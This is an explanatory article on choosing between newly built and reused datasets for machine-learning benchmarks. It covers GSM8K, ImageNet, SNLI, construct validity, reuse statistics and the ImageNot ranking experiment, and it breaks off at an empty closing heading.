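# Building New Datasets or Reusing Existing Ones for Machine Learning Benchmarks

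## What a benchmark is made of and where its data comes from

A machine learning benchmark is a set of test examples with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each example, or item, usually consists of an input (a question, a sentence, a photograph) and a correct answer, called the label. To score a model, developers run it on the inputs and count how often its output matches the label. Benchmark builders can collect existing material, such as web text, school exams, code repositories or an older benchmark, or they can create new items or labels specifically for the benchmark. Existing material is usually cheaper, but whether it is good enough depends on what the builder wants to measure.

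Shared test sets became the normal way to compare methods between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded years of AI work that fell far short of its promises. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, a DARPA programme manager named Charles Wayne had a government standards institute prepare shared speech data and judged projects by their accuracy on it. One early product was TIMIT, which first appeared in 1988 and contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its parts: public training data, competitors who all try to predict the same labels, and a referee who scores them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral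 student, began distributing a collection of datasets that let researchers test new algorithms on the same data as earlier ones. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) dated the rise of benchmarks in their field to the late 1990s and early 2000s, and recalled that people had previously shown off systems with toy demonstrations. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to "one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

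### From construct to claim

A benchmark builder names a construct, the ability or property to measure, and picks a task that stands in for it. The task needs items, the items need labels, and a metric turns the model's answers into a score. Someone then bases a claim in a paper on that score. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems from OpenAI, illustrates all of these steps, and *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes most of them in detail.

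The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly, so the benchmark uses a proxy task in which the model reads a short word problem and works out a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that education researchers dispute what mathematical reasoning is. They add that the makers of the benchmark MATH had problem-solving in mind, while those of FrontierMath were thinking of contributions to mathematical research. They recommend writing down an explicit definition before measuring anything. People can then debate whether the definition is right separately from whether the items fit it, and people who know the subject but not machine learning can join in.

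GSM8K has 8,500 maths problems, of which about 1,000 form the test set. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one from the training set, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must give the total (72). Solutions take two to eight steps and need nothing beyond early algebra. Cobbe and colleagues hired contractors to write the problems rather than scraping them from the web, because earlier collections had many near-copies of the same template, and in one of them, MathQA, around 30 per cent of the data had inconsistencies. They found the contractors first through the freelance site Upwork and then through the data-labelling company Surge AI, and computed similarity scores between problems to catch writers who reused a template.

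The same contractors wrote the solutions that serve as labels. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or dropped those on which the answers differed. A second check on a smaller sample found disagreement on 1.7 per cent of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues take as an estimate of the share that are broken or ambiguous. A model that reasons perfectly may therefore score a percentage point or two below 100.

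GSM8K is scored by exact match. An item counts as one if the final number equals the label and zero otherwise, and the score is the average. The written reasoning is not scored, so a model can get full credit for a correct number reached by faulty steps. The average also has sampling error. For a model that solves 80 per cent of 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

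Freiesleben and Zezulka begin with the most modest claim a benchmark score can support, which is that the model would do about as well on new problems from the same source. This claim requires enough test items, drawn independently from a single population and independent of the models (nobody trained on them). Anything more ambitious needs further assumptions, which they write as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yields the inference I. In practice, A tends to go unstated. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score does not separate these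 skills.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned models and estimated, naively by their own account, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems in GSM8K. Two years later *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5 per cent with 1.3 billion parameters, several million times fewer. Much of the gain came from synthetic training data, in which a language model had written new problems in imitation of grade-school ones. The small model does solve such problems, but to conclude that it reasons as well as a model with 10^16 parameters would have done, we have to assume that practice on similar problems improves reasoning in general and not just performance on this type of question.

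### How much of a benchmark is found

Found data is material that people produced for some other purpose and researchers later collected. It sometimes comes with labels. A film review on a website often carries a star rating, so a researcher testing whether models recognise opinions can use the review as the input and the stars as the label, without paying annotators. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, also used existing ratings, but without any text. Contestants predicted missing entries in a table of some 100 million ratings that nearly 500,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films. The subscribers had not volunteered for research, and *Datasets* recounts that two computer scientists identified some of them by matching the ratings to public ones elsewhere. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled its plans for a second contest.

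Other benchmarks add new labels to existing material. The candidate pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came from search engines and the photo site Flickr. About 49,000 crowdworkers in 167 countries then judged whether each picture showed what the search term named. Crowdworkers are non-specialists paid by the task, usually through an online platform, which for ImageNet was Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

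Researchers can also reuse a whole dataset, including its labels, to study a new question. The Adult dataset holds nearly 50,000 records from a 1994 US census database, and its original task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness adopted it, largely because few other public datasets record race and gender. But it is poorly suited to the problem they set out to study, which is that models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Almost all the Black people and almost all the women in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model can usually be right about them by predicting a low income. A standard model is about 85 per cent accurate overall, but 91 per cent accurate on Black people and nearly 93 per cent on women.

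Items written from scratch are at the far end. GSM8K is mostly of this kind, but its contractors received seed questions from the language model GPT-3, which they could use unchanged, revise or ignore. Most benchmarks mix sources. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 33.6 per cent of benchmarks drew their items from a single source.

SNLI, a well-known dataset introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), mixes reused and new data. Its task, natural language inference (NLI), is to judge whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves its truth open. The instructions to workers give the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must then be true, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch"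 cannot be true of the same scene, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is neutral. Nearly all the premises are photo captions from an older collection, while about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. The dataset contains some 570,000 labelled pairs. GLUE, an influential later benchmark assembled from existing datasets, includes several NLI tasks.

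Besides saving money, the captions helped SNLI avoid a source of disagreement between annotators. Suppose one sentence says that a boat sank in the Pacific and another says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same event, so two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting up the writing task so that both sentences in every pair describe a single photographed scene. If they had paired sentences from the web, it would have been unclear whether both described the same event.

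### Readymade and custommade data

Social scientists face the same choice between reusing data and creating it. In *1.4 Themes of this book*, part of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik calls data readymade when a researcher repurposes something that a company or government created for its own ends, and custommade when a researcher creates it to answer a specific question. He illustrates the distinction with Marcel Duchamp, who presented ordinary objects as art, and Michelangelo, who spent three years carving his David.

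Robert Groves makes nearly the same distinction in *"Designed Data" and "Organic Data"* (2011), written while he was director of the US Census Bureau. Organic data accumulates as a by-product of other activity, from search engines, traffic cameras and shop scanners. Designed data comes from surveys and censuses, where someone decides the purpose before asking the questions, so much of the resulting data is useful. Groves compares organic data to the output of typewriters on which some keys do not work and nobody knows which. In *Three Eras of Survey Research* (2011), he adds that fewer people were answering surveys and each completed interview cost more, while organic data was nearly free.

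A problem much like the broken keys arose in NLI, where strong models kept failing on negation. Stanford's *NLP Methods and Metrics, Part 4* (2023), a recorded lecture, explains that the models' training datasets contained very little negation, so nobody could tell whether the models were unable to learn it or had not seen enough of it. The lecturer's group built a small test set, MoNLI, by making controlled word substitutions in existing SNLI sentences, with negation in half of the cases. BERT, a leading language model of the time, did very well on the cases without negation and scored close to zero on the rest. After a modest amount of training on negated examples, it handled those too. The failure therefore came from a gap in the training data, which the group needed specially designed examples to discover.

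Salganik and Groves both want to keep using found data. In *7.2.1 The blending of readymades and custommades*, Salganik warns that researchers who insist on readymades will struggle because good ones are rare, and that those who insist on custommades will give up scale. He expects hybrids. Stanford's lecture describes a similar trade-off for language data. Found text is plentiful, cheap and genuine, but researchers are limited to what already exists. Text from crowdworkers can cover things that rarely appear in found text, but it costs more and may sound contrived. For DynaSent, a dataset of opinionated sentences, workers who edited existing sentences produced longer sentences with a richer vocabulary, much closer to real reviews, than workers who started from a blank page.

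The comparison with surveys fails in one respect. A survey researcher can usually say which population the sample should represent, such as all adults in a country, and can often get a list of addresses or telephone numbers. No such list exists for grade-school mathematics problems, and benchmark builders have to decide what the population is. Builders who collect whatever problems are easily available make that decision by default.

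### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to find out whether a personality questionnaire, for example, measured personality at all. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) notes that disciplines group the parts of construct validity differently. Four of these parts matter most for choosing data.

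Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's items cover all the important aspects of the construct, rather than only those that were easy to collect. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these questions will hardly test whether a model can handle large numbers, which language models struggle with.

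Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. Writing a database query that answers a user's question is a complete real-world task, while answering a multiple-choice exam question usually is not. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Found data often has an advantage here because real people produced it for real reasons, but this helps only if their reasons resemble those of the model's future users.

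Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Tests that agree can still share a flaw, so their scores also shouldn't vary with anything unrelated to the construct. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that results on some mathematics benchmarks rose and fell with how often particular numbers occurred in a model's training data.

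Predictive validity, the most practical of the four, is the degree to which a score forecasts something outside the test. For AI systems, that is mostly performance in real deployment (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). A school that picks a tutoring model by its GSM8K score is relying on predictive validity. Checking it would mean comparing the scores of several models with how much their pupils learned. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2 per cent of benchmark papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

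Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a score, not of the dataset itself. Wallach and colleagues hold that evidence of validity from one context does not carry over to another, so anyone who puts an existing test to a new use has to examine it again. The Adult records may be suitable for comparing how well two algorithms predict income, but a researcher who wants to know how the same algorithms treat women would first have to ask why nearly every woman in the data has the same label.

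## The case against relying on existing data, and the replies

Researchers who reused the Adult records for a new question were following ordinary practice. Bean and colleagues tallied the sources of items in new benchmarks, and *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tallied which datasets researchers use. Both found heavy use of existing data. Whether this does any harm depends largely on what someone wants to conclude from a score.

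### Where new benchmarks get their items

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, screened these for relevance and left 522, which 29 expert reviewers cut to 445. The team checked the automatic screening on 50 papers that people had also sorted. The model rejected one of the nine papers that people would have kept, and kept two that it should have rejected.

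One main reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including where the items came from. The makers wrote new items by hand for 43.3 per cent of the benchmarks, reused data from earlier benchmarks for 42.6 per cent, took items from human exams or other existing sources for 38.2 per cent, and generated items with a language model for 31.2 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because benchmarks often have several sources.

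For 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, the makers chose items solely by convenience sampling, which means using whatever datasets were easy to get. For another 27.0 per cent they combined this with some other method, bringing the total to 39.3 per cent. Only 17.1 per cent involved any random sampling.

Some of these figures reappear with a different meaning in the part of the paper that gives recommendations:

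| Figure | Meaning in the results | Meaning in the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 38.2% | Used human exams or other existing sources | Reused earlier benchmarks or human exams |
| 27.0% | Combined convenience sampling with another method | Used convenience sampling |
| 7.7% | Took all items from one other benchmark | Improved on an older version of a benchmark |

The results are safer to rely on. If 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks reused an earlier benchmark, the share that reused either a benchmark or an exam cannot be as low as 38.2 per cent.

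To check the coding's consistency, pairs of reviewers independently answered the questions for a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The average over all questions was 0.524. Kappa was 0.561 for the source of the items but only 0.122 for the sampling method, even though two answers only had to share 30% of the options either reviewer had ticked to count as agreeing. The finding that about four in ten new benchmarks reuse older ones is therefore reasonably solid, but the figures on convenience sampling are rough.

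The review probably understates reuse, because Bean and colleagues left out papers that only repackaged or slightly changed earlier benchmarks. They also covered only conference papers, so the review misses benchmarks that companies release on their own.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to prefer newly constructed datasets. They argue that a builder who reuses data has less control over construct validity and fewer choices of task and metric, and that the items are more likely to be in the training data of the models under test. They accept reuse if the builder documents what came from where, discusses the weaknesses of the original, explains every change and compares scores on the old and new versions. Their advice rests on these arguments, since they did not test whether the benchmarks with new items were more valid than the others.

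### How datasets travel between research communities

In June 2021, Koch and colleagues downloaded data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets to which volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers contributed. They grouped the papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or facial recognition, and measured how far each task's research community concentrates on a few datasets. This analysis covers 2,063 datasets, 26,691 papers and 133 tasks.

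For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and the average number of uses is x̄, then

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Koch and colleagues multiply this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets has this value if researchers used one of them 17 times and each of the other four twice. After controlling for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In language processing, concentration grew more slowly, if at all, and the direction of the trend depended on the statistical model.

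In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task. Researchers designed ImageNet for recognising and locating objects, for example, but now regularly use it to evaluate image generation as well. Most research communities had created more datasets for their own task than they had imported from others, so a shortage does not explain the borrowing. The most widely used datasets also came from a small number of elite institutions, so those institutions' choices about what to collect affect research well outside their own.

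The individual counts are noisy, because the catalogue recorded a paper as using a dataset if the paper mentioned it several times. But the results barely changed when Koch and colleagues repeated the analysis without some of their cleaning steps.

Researchers outside machine learning also reuse datasets. For learning analytics, a field that studies data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) lists 172 datasets from 204 papers. Researchers had taken 116 of these datasets (67.4 per cent) from earlier publications. The list includes only open datasets, so it misses original data that researchers kept private, and the true share of reuse is probably lower.

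### What existing data settles in advance

The first argument against reusing a dataset is that someone else has already chosen its task, sample and labels, usually with a different question in mind. Someone who builds a new dataset can choose all three to suit their own question.

Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, explain that people can define a task by describing it ("write down what the speaker says") or by pointing to a set of examples, such as a thousand recordings with their transcripts. Anyone can check whether examples match a description that came first, but when the examples come first, researchers tend to treat whatever links the inputs to the labels as a real task. In a 2020 competition that the survey cites, the organisers had short texts by German students, along with the students' grades and IQ scores,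 and asked competitors to reconstruct the ranking of the students from the texts alone. The existence of the data made this task look sensible, although nobody had shown that a few short answers contain enough information about a person's IQ, or that the score is worth predicting.

A model may do well on such a task and still mislead people. Paullada and colleagues describe a model that appeared to recognise people's sexuality from photographs of their faces. A later audit found that it was instead picking up stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation.

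An existing dataset contains whatever its original collectors were able to get. The photographs in object recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries, and OntoNotes, which researchers use to test whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, has very few female pronouns. These gaps may not have mattered to the first users, but the shortage of female pronouns matters a great deal to someone who uses OntoNotes to test whether a model handles "she" as well as "he".

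Labels are the easiest part of a dataset to overlook, because they can be correct and still not fit the question a benchmark is meant to answer. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, which usually means only that the named object is visible somewhere. Many photographs contain several objects, and sometimes the named one is in the background or partly hidden. A model that names the most prominent object in such a photograph is marked wrong. The labels suit the question "Is there a notebook in this picture?" better than "What is this a picture of?", but most people who read an ImageNet score have the second question in mind.

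Reuse also separates data from the people it describes. The US National Institutes of Health collected medical records from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community in Arizona with a high rate of diabetes. Researchers have since used the resulting dataset thousands of times as a practice problem for algorithms unrelated to diabetes. Paullada and colleagues note that this research did not significantly reduce the disease in the community. The original collectors also cannot easily withdraw a dataset once they have shared it. In 2014, Duke University researchers filmed people on campus with eight cameras, without their consent, and shared the footage openly. They withdrew it in 2019 after press reports, but copies stayed available and researchers kept publishing work based on them.

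### Claims and incentives

A dataset with a narrow sample and imperfect labels can still be a good test of something narrow. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues object to the claims people make about the scores. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things that tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

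Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of general abilities are put together in much the same way. One would expect a test of visual or language understanding to draw its tasks from some theory of what vision or language involves, but they found that ImageNet and GLUE were "samples of convenience", made from what the teams could easily get. ImageNet's creators nevertheless wrote that it offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and others have cited progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI. The Common Task Framework, by contrast, began with narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where researchers could check whether the test resembled the job.

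The complaint is older than these benchmarks. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on the popular datasets in the collection that David Aha started in 1987. Wagstaff observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

This is a strong argument against inflated claims but a weaker one for building new data. ImageNet's makers commissioned its labels themselves, yet no finite set of photographs would have justified what they wrote about it. Paullada and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, warning that making datasets more representative or more difficult, one after another, could become a game of "whack-a-mole" as long as researchers define progress by scores. They want datasets collected carefully and in consultation with subject experts, and they accept that these will cost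 more and therefore be smaller.

Koch and colleagues attribute researchers' reliance on existing datasets to the way research is rewarded. A record score on a well-known benchmark is widely seen as necessary for publication, so an author with a new method has good reason to test it on a dataset that reviewers will recognise. Building a dataset takes a long time and brings less credit. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google describe interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which early neglect of the data caused trouble much later. The interviews were about applications such as health care and farming, so they are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, but they show the same preference for model work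 over data work.

Researchers have slightly more incentive to build datasets than they once did. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Preview of "Data and its (dis)contents"*, mention that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had introduced a separate track for papers on datasets. But recognition does not guarantee wide use. Among the winners of a dataset prize in learning analytics, two datasets each appeared in six of the papers surveyed and another in only one. Good benchmarks are also hard to design. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising a score is expensive, but that people know much better how to do this than how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best current models.

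### Why existing data may be the better choice

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then at Google, is the best-known defence of using existing data. They advised researchers to use the large amounts of data available instead of hoping for annotated data that does not exist. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced quickly because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, leaving behind huge numbers of matched inputs and outputs. People label parts of speech only for research, so a project that depends on such labels has to wait for experts to produce them.

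Paullada and colleagues blame this way of thinking for a turn towards indiscriminate collection from the web, in which researchers dismissed skilled annotation as slow and expensive and lost sight of the human judgement in their data. The two sides partly have different uses of data in mind. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira were mainly concerned with training, where a model may need millions of examples. A test set can be far smaller, and the one in GSM8K has about 1,000 problems, few enough for a team to write and check. But the point Halevy and colleagues make about everyday tasks also applies to testing. Someone evaluating English-to-French translation has little reason to commission new translations if professionals have already produced good ones that the models have not seen.

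There is also a practical case for reusing data. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide for organisers of machine learning contests, calls building a dataset from scratch tedious and notes that many public datasets are licensed for free use. Builders can also keep the inputs and replace the labels. For the second version of a contest called First Impressions, the organisers kept the original video and sound but added transcripts and a new "interview" label to study whether models can explain their predictions.

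Reuse also gives researchers something no individual builder can supply, a dataset that everyone else uses. Koch and colleagues worry about concentration, but they also note that once a rich institution has paid for the data, poorer ones can take part. They add that researchers can compare two methods on a single agreed measure without waiting for peer review or a theory to settle the matter. If every team built its own test, most published scores would not be comparable.

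Existing data can also be more realistic than data made for research. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet from a huge web collection of pictures and captions, choosing the pictures for each class by caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version, and Shirali and Hardt trace the difference to the selection process. ImageNet's crowdworkers looked at each candidate picture before accepting it, so they could favour pictures that showed the object in a typical and obvious way. A caption contains much less information about how a picture looks, so selecting by caption lets through more of the ordinary variety. The human checking that made ImageNet's labels more accurate also made its photographs less like those people really take.

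Web data is also a selective sample of the world. Captions taken from the web, for example, favour people who post pictures online and describe them in words. Anna Rogers, in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021), weighs the arguments for and against deliberately selecting language data and concludes that the choice is partly an illusion, because researchers always select their data and can only decide how much thought to put into it.

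Newly made data has its own problems, which are unknown at first. Workers who write examples for a dataset may fall into habits that give away the answer, which researchers call annotation artifacts. Paullada and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on incomplete inputs did quite well on natural language inference (NLI) and reading comprehension, though a person could only have guessed from those inputs. For NLI, the models saw only the hypothesis, without its premise. Crowdworkers had written much of this data specifically for the datasets. Attempts to repair a dataset can fail in the same way. Researchers rearranged VQA, a set of questions about pictures, into a harder version called VQA-CP, and others later found that randomly generated answers did well on it. An old dataset has usually been through years of this kind of scrutiny, and SuperGLUE required its tasks to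 have existing training data to avoid the risks of new datasets.

People have had time to find the flaws in an old dataset, but the longer a test has been public, the more likely it is that models have trained on it and so may know its answers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made from real bug reports in public software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra names contamination and errors in the reference answers among the recurring problems of coding benchmarks.

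### Rankings and the ImageNot experiment

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks while conceding nearly everything above. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the complaints, from narrow research goals and exploited artifacts to social bias and underpaid annotators, and comments, "All of this is true." Hardt argues that benchmarks have nevertheless helped the field advance because their main scientific product is a ranking of models. Even slight changes to the data change the scores, but the order of the models often stays the same.

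Benjamin Recht and colleagues provided early evidence in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. The size of the drop depended on how much agreement among annotators they required before accepting a picture. With a stricter threshold, and when any of a model's top five guesses could count as correct, the best models lost a point or less. Under that threshold, none of the thirteen leading models moved more than one place in the ranking.

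The two test sets were meant to be as similar as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the ranking would hold on a dataset made as different from ImageNet as they could manage. They copied only the size of ImageNet's competition set, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web. The classes were nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, excluding everything that appears in ImageNet. A language model was used to compare captions with the nouns' dictionary definitions, and the pictures with the closest captions went into each class without anyone looking at them to check the labels.

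ImageNot is much messier than ImageNet. ImageNet's creators checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the labels were right. ImageNot has no such guarantee, and its classes are an arbitrary assortment, whereas ImageNet has many closely related classes, including 147 kinds of dog. To measure the difference, Salaudeen and Hardt trained a model to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from, and it was right 97 per cent of the time.

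They then trained nine milestone ImageNet architectures, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt about ten years later, from scratch on ImageNot and tested each on held-out ImageNot images. Since they already knew which ranking would be a striking result, they had to avoid adjusting the training until it appeared. They started with the settings that had worked for ImageNet, fixed the number of training runs per model in advance, and widened the search for better settings only if a model failed to train at all.

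All nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, at roughly 40 to 60 per cent compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the best model's accuracy was about one and a half times AlexNet's on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each model's relative improvement over AlexNet on one dataset against that on the other, the fitted line had a slope of 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99.

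A simple calculation shows why bad labels need not disturb a ranking. Suppose a test has k classes and someone replaces a fraction r of its labels with random ones. A model that was right with frequency a on the original labels now scores about

(1 − r)a + r/k.

Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy as long as some of the labels are intact, so the better model still ranks first. With 1,000 classes and 30 per cent random labels, true accuracies of 57 and 85 per cent become measured accuracies of about 40 and 60 per cent. These happen to be close to the ImageNot figures, although the cause there is more complicated because the models also trained on noisy data and the pictures are more varied. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has extended the idea. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, the best way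 to rank models is to collect one label per item and label more items.

The calculation also shows that noise shrinks the gap between two models by the factor 1 − r. At 30 per cent noise, a test needs about twice as many items to separate them as reliably. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the models being compared. LAION-5B was filtered with a model called CLIP, which was used to discard pictures that did not seem to match their captions. ImageNot would therefore be a poor test for comparing CLIP with its rivals, because CLIP helped select its images.

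Another, more basic limit of the experiment is that all nine architectures became famous because they did well on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet would probably have gone largely unnoticed, even if it would have excelled on ImageNot, and so could not be among the nine. Salaudeen and Hardt show that the successes of the ImageNet years were not peculiar to ImageNet, but they cannot show whether researchers working with ImageNot would have found the same designs or missed better ones.

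### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is usually enough for someone who wants to know whether a new architecture or training method improves on the old one. Evidence from image classification suggests that cheap, noisy, existing data can provide that ranking. Someone building a benchmark for this purpose therefore has little reason to pay for perfect labels or a carefully representative sample. Salaudeen and Hardt draw this conclusion, though they add that accuracy on a well-curated dataset remains important.

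Many claims based on benchmarks are about how good a model is, and a ranking alone cannot support them. A hospital considering a diagnostic model needs to know how often it will be wrong, and learning that it beats eight other models does not help if all nine are poor. Comparisons with people also need more than a ranking of models. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a careful person will lose points for correct answers, while a model trained on data with the same mistakes may have learned to reproduce them. Hardt also warns that artifacts are especially misleading in comparisons of humans with machines. When technology executives tell shareholders their model's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they are presenting it as a measure of ability.

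A ranking of models shows little about which ability a test measures. Larger models with better training tend to do better at many things at once, so a test of reading comprehension and a test of trivia may rank the same models in the same order. Even if the rankings agree, a researcher who wants to claim that a model understands what it reads needs questions that can't be answered without reading the passage. An overall ranking also may not hold within every group. On the Adult dataset, the model with higher overall accuracy could easily be worse at identifying the few women who earn more than $50,000.

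Even for comparing methods, the evidence for reusing benchmarks comes mainly from a time when every competitor trained on the same images. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of web text, and outsiders rarely know what it included. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed. A worse model may rank first because it trained on more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires suitable training data and access to the models.

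On benchmarks that combine many tasks, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so its average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth place there. A's average is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular multi-task benchmarks, and concludes that these benchmarks lack the stable rankings of the ImageNet years.

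## Checking whether an existing dataset fits the question

Before adopting an existing dataset, a benchmark builder should write down the claim that the score must support. "Model A does arithmetic better than model B" requires only a ranking, while "This model can do the arithmetic in an engineering report without a calculator" is about one model and specifies the material and the conditions. The more exact the claim, the easier it is to tell whether a dataset can support it.

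The builder should then list what the items must contain. For the engineering report, the list might include large numbers, decimals and unit conversions, and roughly how common each should be. Making this list before looking at any data is safer, because a builder who has already seen a dataset can easily end up listing what it contains.

### A contest with convenient numbers

AIME, the calculator-free mathematics contest that Bean and colleagues give as an example, would not pass this check. The Mathematical Association of America runs it to find and encourage talented students, and the answers to all 15 questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Easy numbers make sense for a contest about problem-solving, but a high score doesn't show whether a model can multiply two five-digit numbers.

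Many models cannot multiply large numbers accurately. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits in both numbers times the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 4 × 4 = 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a difficulty of 100. Accuracy fell sharply as difficulty rose, and was often close to zero above 100. Small models become inaccurate at much lower difficulties. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested a model with about two billion parameters, which was right 66.6 per cent of the time when neither number had more than two digits and 26.5 per cent when both had three.

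Whether this gap matters depends on the claim being tested and its conditions. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often hand large calculations to a software tool. Models that reason at length before answering also do better, although *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on a single calculation. A test of whether an assistant with a calculator does arithmetic correctly should let it use the calculator. For a claim about solving contest problems, AIME's easy numbers help because a model will rarely lose points through bad arithmetic. A builder interested in both abilities could keep the AIME questions and add a separate set of multiplications, which a program can easily generate along with their answers.

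### Reading the documentation and the items

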